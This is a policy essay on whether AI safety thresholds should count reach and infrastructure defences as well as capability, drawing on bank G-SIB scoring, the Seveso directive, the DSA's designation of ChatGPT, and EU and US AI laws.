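| Overall | | 282.5, rounded up to 283 |

Under the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a bank goes on the list at 130 points, and the extra capital it must hold rises in steps of 100 points. With 283 points, this bank must hold extra capital worth 1.5 per cent of its assets, adjusted for their riskiness. Without the cap on substitutability, it would score 350 and have to hold 2 per cent. The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the highest occupied group, BNP Paribas moved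 up a group and Japan's MUFG moved down.

The Committee chose simple indicators because it did not trust more ambitious methods. In 2019 it noted that models for estimating each bank's contribution to systemic risk were at a very early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters. AI risk modelling is in much the same position, so an index of AI dependence could reasonably start with simple indicators too, such as the share of hospitals that rely on a model, the payments its agents make and the time customers would need to switch to another. Such an index would flag a supplier like CrowdStrike before a faulty update, but it would miss a little-used model that could help someone design a pathogen.

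Averaging scores across categories can miss a hub that is important in only one of them. Suppose one bank handled every payment in the sample and did nothing else. It would reach the cap of 500 in one category and score zero in the others, for an overall score of 100, which is below the cut-off. The rule lets supervisors add such a bank to the list by judgement, but only in exceptional cases. An average of this kind could also have missed McColo, the spammers' hosting company.

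The scores are also relative. If every bank doubled its lending to other banks, each bank's share of the total, and therefore its score, would stay the same, although a failure would spread further. An AI index built on market shares would likewise stay the same if every hospital in a country connected agents to its network. It would also need an absolute measure, such as the proportion of hospitals whose agents can change patient records.

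Banks can change their behavior to lower their score. A March 2026 document on American capital surcharges, published on govinfo, discusses averaging indicators over time, which makes it harder for a bank to shrink its figures just for the reporting date. It also discusses "cliff effects", where a tiny change in the score causes a large jump in the capital required. An AI company with 9,990 business customers would have the same incentive to stay below a trigger set at 10,000.

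### Chemical plants and their neighbours

The EU's Seveso directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical plant in 1976, covers sites that hold more than set amounts of dangerous substances. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) divides these sites into two tiers, with stricter duties for the upper tier. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with 25 tonnes is in the upper. The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43 per cent of them in the upper tier, according to a report published by the Council of the EU.

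The amount of chlorine measures the hazard, much as a capability test does. *Article 9 Domino effects* then covers the surroundings. It requires national authorities to identify sites where a major accident could be more likely or worse because of their location, their closeness to one another and what they store. For example, a fire at a fuel depot is more dangerous if it can reach a chlorine tank. The article sets no distance or formula, so the result depends on the judgement of each country's experts.

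This rule usefully divides responsibility between the authority and the operators. The authority must survey the whole industrial estate, using the operators' own reports, requests for more information and inspections, so that the manager of one plant doesn't have to. If it knows something about the neighbourhood that an operator needs and lacks, it must pass that on. The operators must then exchange information and allow for the combined danger in their own safety plans.

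An AI regulator could do something similar by finding groups of hospitals or water companies whose agents use the same model or can act on each other's systems, then telling each member what it depends on. The main difficulty is that these connections can change quickly. A chlorine tank stays in place for decades, but a hospital can give an agent access to a supplier's ordering system in an afternoon. The regulator would need hospitals to report new connections as they make them, because the findings of an inspection every year or two would soon be mostly out of date.

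### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act uses the simplest trigger of the three. An online platform or search engine that reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated "very large". It must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates for elections, public security and children, among other things, and submit to independent audits.

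User numbers are a poor measure of danger. In the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, Wikipedia has 151.1 million monthly users, more than TikTok's 135.9 million. The threshold of 45 million users still works as a trigger because it only determines who has to carry out an assessment, and the assessment can distinguish an encyclopaedia from a video feed. Most of the user figures come from the companies. A service can also leave the list, as the pornographic site Stripchat did in 2025 when the Commission found that it was below the threshold.

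On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, which reported 159.1 million monthly users, under the Digital Services Act. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because ChatGPT can search the web. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". The Act's stricter duties apply by January 2027.

Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, a fraction of the Europeans who use ChatGPT, but they consider the question of coverage open. The decision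 does not appear to separate the two functions, and OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission had not published the decision by early November.

The answer matters because the persuasion experiments measured conversation. If only search counts, OpenAI will have to examine how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, but the assessment might not cover political slant in ordinary conversation. The law does not automatically cover other chatbots either. A Commission spokesman told Reuters that the Commission would decide on large language models "case-by-case", according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*.

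### Where AI law already mixes its measures

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under the wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has capabilities "or an impact equivalent" to those.

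An annex lists what the Commission should consider on the second route. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its number of registered end users and its reach in the EU market. The Commission presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. A small, cheap model could therefore face the strictest duties because many companies depend on it. But the Commission has to weigh all the criteria together, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains, so passing 10,000 businesses does not by itself trigger those duties. None of the criteria measures how well those businesses could withstand a failure or an attack.

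The accompanying *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further. According to CSET, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also requires them to examine sources of risk beyond capability, including the release strategy, the number of users, interactions with other AI systems and the balance between attack and defence. So the assessment is supposed to cover nearly everything that critics of capability thresholds care about.

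It is less clear how thoroughly the code does so. It applies to model providers, who don't necessarily build the products that use their models. They are to consider the surrounding software and computing resources only "as reasonably foreseeable". A developer can foresee that hospitals will use its model, but it can hardly foresee which hospital will connect the model to a 15-year-old scanner.

American state laws are based less on the surrounding infrastructure. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which also rely on compute and revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*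 (2026), and the Illinois law at the start of that year. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Revenue can be a poor measure of reach. A company that publishes its model's weights for free may earn nothing from millions of users, while another earns $500 million from a few large customers. Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, which is a fair reason to use it, but a regulator cannot infer exposure from it.

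Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. The law lets companies choose their safety practices and gives public bodies some power to check what companies report. California could therefore move to other triggers once it knows more. The law already requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

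### One model under four designs

A company that uses capability thresholds could take account of the surrounding infrastructure in four ways. It could keep each threshold and vary the safeguards from one setting to another. It could move the threshold as defences improve or decay. It could add a second trigger based on reach or interconnection. Or it could drop capability and index its safeguards to the infrastructure alone.

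An invented example shows how the results differ. An AI agent helps with office work, but criminals can also use it to break into hospitals' computer systems. Each year 500 attacks reach hospitals that haven't installed the latest updates, and each successful attack costs $2 million. The agent's developer accepts at most $100 million of harm a year. If every attack succeeded, the harm would be $1 billion, so the capability threshold, or highest acceptable success rate, is 10 per cent. The agent succeeds in 8 per cent of tests, so the developer expects $80 million of harm and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

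Six months later, 12,000 businesses use the model. Many hospitals have connected it to shared suppliers, and each break-in now spreads to one more hospital on average, which doubles the cost to $4 million. After a year, the model is still unchanged, but hospitals take 60 days to install updates instead of 30, so twice as many attacks reach an unprotected target.

| | At release | After six months | After a year |
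|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm | $80 million | $160 million | $320 million |
| Keep the threshold at 10%, vary safeguards by setting | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Move the threshold in line with update times | Ordinary (threshold 10%) | Ordinary (10%) | Strict (5%) |
| Add a second trigger at 10,000 business users | Ordinary | New assessment, then strict | Strict |
| Use update times alone, with strict safeguards above 45 days | Ordinary | Ordinary | Strict, for every model |

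**Keeping the threshold** fails here because the company looks at the setting only after a model has crossed 10 per cent. Once a model has crossed it, the approach works well in some cases, such as when the developer and the customer can both see which job the model is doing. *The risk of an AI system does not depend only on the model*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, describes one model in three jobs: summarising notes, ranking job applicants and triggering payments. The worst likely error wastes time in the first job and loses money in the last, so the payment agent needs tighter limits. But in an attack on hospitals, the criminal chooses the setting, so the company has to set its safeguards for the weakest hospital the criminal can reach.

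**Moving the threshold** accounts for the slower updates, but only after harm has been above the limit for six months. The company adjusted its threshold to reflect update times but not the new connections between hospitals. If it had recalculated with all the figures, the threshold would have fallen to 5 per cent after six months and 2.5 per cent after a year. The threshold would rise to 20 per cent if hospitals cut their update time to 15 days and nothing else changed, but a model that the company released on that basis could become too dangerous if the hospitals slowed down again.

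The European Commission can already adjust the EU's compute threshold or add others so that the rule keeps singling out the most advanced models, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). That mostly means raising the threshold as models improve, whereas decaying defences would be a reason to lower it.

Adding a second trigger gives the earliest response in the example, because the company knows how many businesses have registered. But if only 5,000 businesses had used the model and hospitals had still slowed down, harm could have reached $160 million without setting off this trigger. A popular spelling checker would also set it off needlessly. That false alarm does little harm if the trigger only requires a new assessment, but much more if it automatically imposes strict safeguards.

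Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a stricter version with three tiers of access. They rate a system by its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then place the whole system in the strictest tier that any of these indicates. An agent authorized to act on its own for long periods could therefore go into the strictest tier even with middling test scores. This avoids the averaging that would leave the payments bank off the list, but it restricts more systems that turn out to be harmless.

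**Replacing capability** is the worst of the four. After a year, it puts strict safeguards on every model, even a translation program that could not attack anyone. At release, it would have allowed ordinary safeguards for a far more dangerous model that succeeds half the time and would have had an expected harm of $500 million. Critics of capability thresholds mostly do not propose this, since the balance between offence and defence that Narayanan and Kapoor want to track includes what attackers can do.

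The other three designs can work together. A company can use a moving threshold to detect decaying defences, a trigger for reach to detect new dependence, and rules that vary by setting to help decide how to respond to either. All three depend on the company still being able to tighten its safeguards. If it had published the model's weights at release, it would have learned of the danger after six months and could have done little except warn the hospitals. For published weights, the threshold should reflect the weakest defences the developer can plausibly expect while people are still using copies of the model.

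### Who has the figures and who can act

No company could fill in the table by itself, even in this simple example. A developer can test its model and count its customers, but it doesn't know how quickly a hospital installs updates or which suppliers that hospital shares with others. This lack of information is the most serious practical objection to any index that includes infrastructure.

Banks and chemical plants raise the same difficulty, and for both, a public authority makes the overall assessment. An AI regulator could do this too, but it would need information that nobody currently collects in one place.

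| What the assessor needs to know | Who has the information | Who could act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model attacks | The developer and outside testers | The developer, by limiting access |
| Who uses the model, and what its agents can reach | The company that hosts it and its customers | The customers, by removing an agent's permissions |
| How quickly hospitals install updates | Each hospital | The hospital, if the health service pays for staff |
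| How many hospitals depend on the same model or supplier | Nobody, unless a regulator collects it | The regulator, by requiring a backup |

A second difficulty is that dividing the labour can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. A bank's capital requirement depends on its own score, which it can reduce by selling some of its derivatives. But if slow hospitals cause a stricter threshold, the restriction falls on the developer, and the hospitals have no new reason to hurry. They may even have less reason, since they can rely on the developer to hold the model back.

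Each party should answer for its own part of the assessment, because a single duty shared by a developer, a cloud company and 500 hospitals would let each of them wait for the others. The developer would be at fault for a bad test or a careless release, the hospital for giving an agent access it didn't need, and the regulator for failing to notice that half the country's hospitals used one supplier. The hospital would also need funding to meet its duty, since a fine would leave it with even less to spend on updates.

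Somebody also has to decide which safeguards follow. Toh and Jain compare three options. Developers can classify their own models, which is quick, but nobody verifies the result. Legislators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each classification based on published tests. Illinois's audits will bring developers closer to that system, but an auditor of OpenAI or Anthropic will still have no right to inspect a hospital.

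### Late figures and expired assessments

The designation of ChatGPT shows how slowly a reach index can work. ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT faces EU’s toughest platform rules after 120 million users*. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026. It took until 31 August. The extra duties will start about 15 months after the end of the six-month period. If open-weight models trail the best ones by about three months, several generations of capability could spread in that time.

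Much of the delay came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is, so the next chatbot may go through faster. But any count of users involves some delay, because a service has to gain users before they can be counted. The bank scores are slow as well, since the list published each November uses figures from the end of the previous year. That delay is tolerable for banks because they change gradually, but AI agents change too quickly for it. It therefore makes sense to let a capability test trigger the first assessment and use reach for later ones.

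A favourable assessment can also go out of date while everyone continues to rely on it. In the example, the company's release decision assumed that hospitals would install updates within 30 days. When that stopped being true, nothing alerted the company. The assessment should therefore list its main assumptions, name somebody to check each one, and set an expiry date. If the assessment is forgotten, it then lapses, and the company has to justify the release again or tighten its safeguards.

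Events can force an earlier review. Useful triggers would include a model passing 10,000 business users, an update that lets it use payment systems, and a survey showing that hospitals have slowed down. The developer already has most of the information needed for the first two. The survey is the weak point because it needs regular funding from a government that may have other priorities.

Incident reports can fill part of the gap, because they show which defence failed. Under the European deadlines in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents, and California allows 15 days. A report about one hospital could prompt a check of every other hospital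 with the same supplier, much as a component failure in one aircraft leads to inspections of others.

The reports are limited because someone usually has to suffer harm first, and the developer may never hear about it. If an agent at a hospital cancels operations by mistake, the hospital's managers will know long before the company that trained the model. It helps that California's reporting system accepts reports from the public as well as developers, but requiring hospitals and utilities to report AI incidents would help more. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and they include how to sort those reports among the choices still to be made.

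### When a company points to other people's defences

Companies could misuse an assessment that counts defences. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model has a strong incentive to predict that hospitals will patch faster, that banks will improve their checks and that people will learn to distrust what they see. If the prediction is wrong, the harm falls on the hospitals. Society does sometimes adapt, but a developer can too easily claim in a release report that it will.

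Existing rules give little or no credit for this kind of argument. The Basel Committee forbids supervisors to consider the quality of a country's arrangements for handling failed banks when they decide which banks belong on the list. A bank's home supervisor must justify a proposal more strongly if it would lower the capital requirement than if it would raise it, presumably because supervisors may favour their own banks. In the EU, a developer above the compute threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk, but only with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Toh and Jain apply the same principle to purpose, so a company cannot get a dangerous model into a lower tier by offering it for education.

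A rule for AI could copy this asymmetry. Safeguards would tighten as soon as there was evidence of weak defences, but evidence of strong defences would lead to looser safeguards only after an outsider had tested them. Hospitals and developers would get less reward for improving security, and some useful models would stay restricted for longer than necessary. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for irreversible harms. They may be too great for ordinary fraud, so a bank that calls every customer back could reasonably get access sooner.

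The test would also have to cover the weakest defence, because an attacker can choose which one to face. Even if 37 of the 38 DNA suppliers that received disguised orders for influenza fragments had refused them, an attacker could have bought from the other one, so a developer could not have cited the industry's screening as a reason to relax its safeguards against biological weapons.
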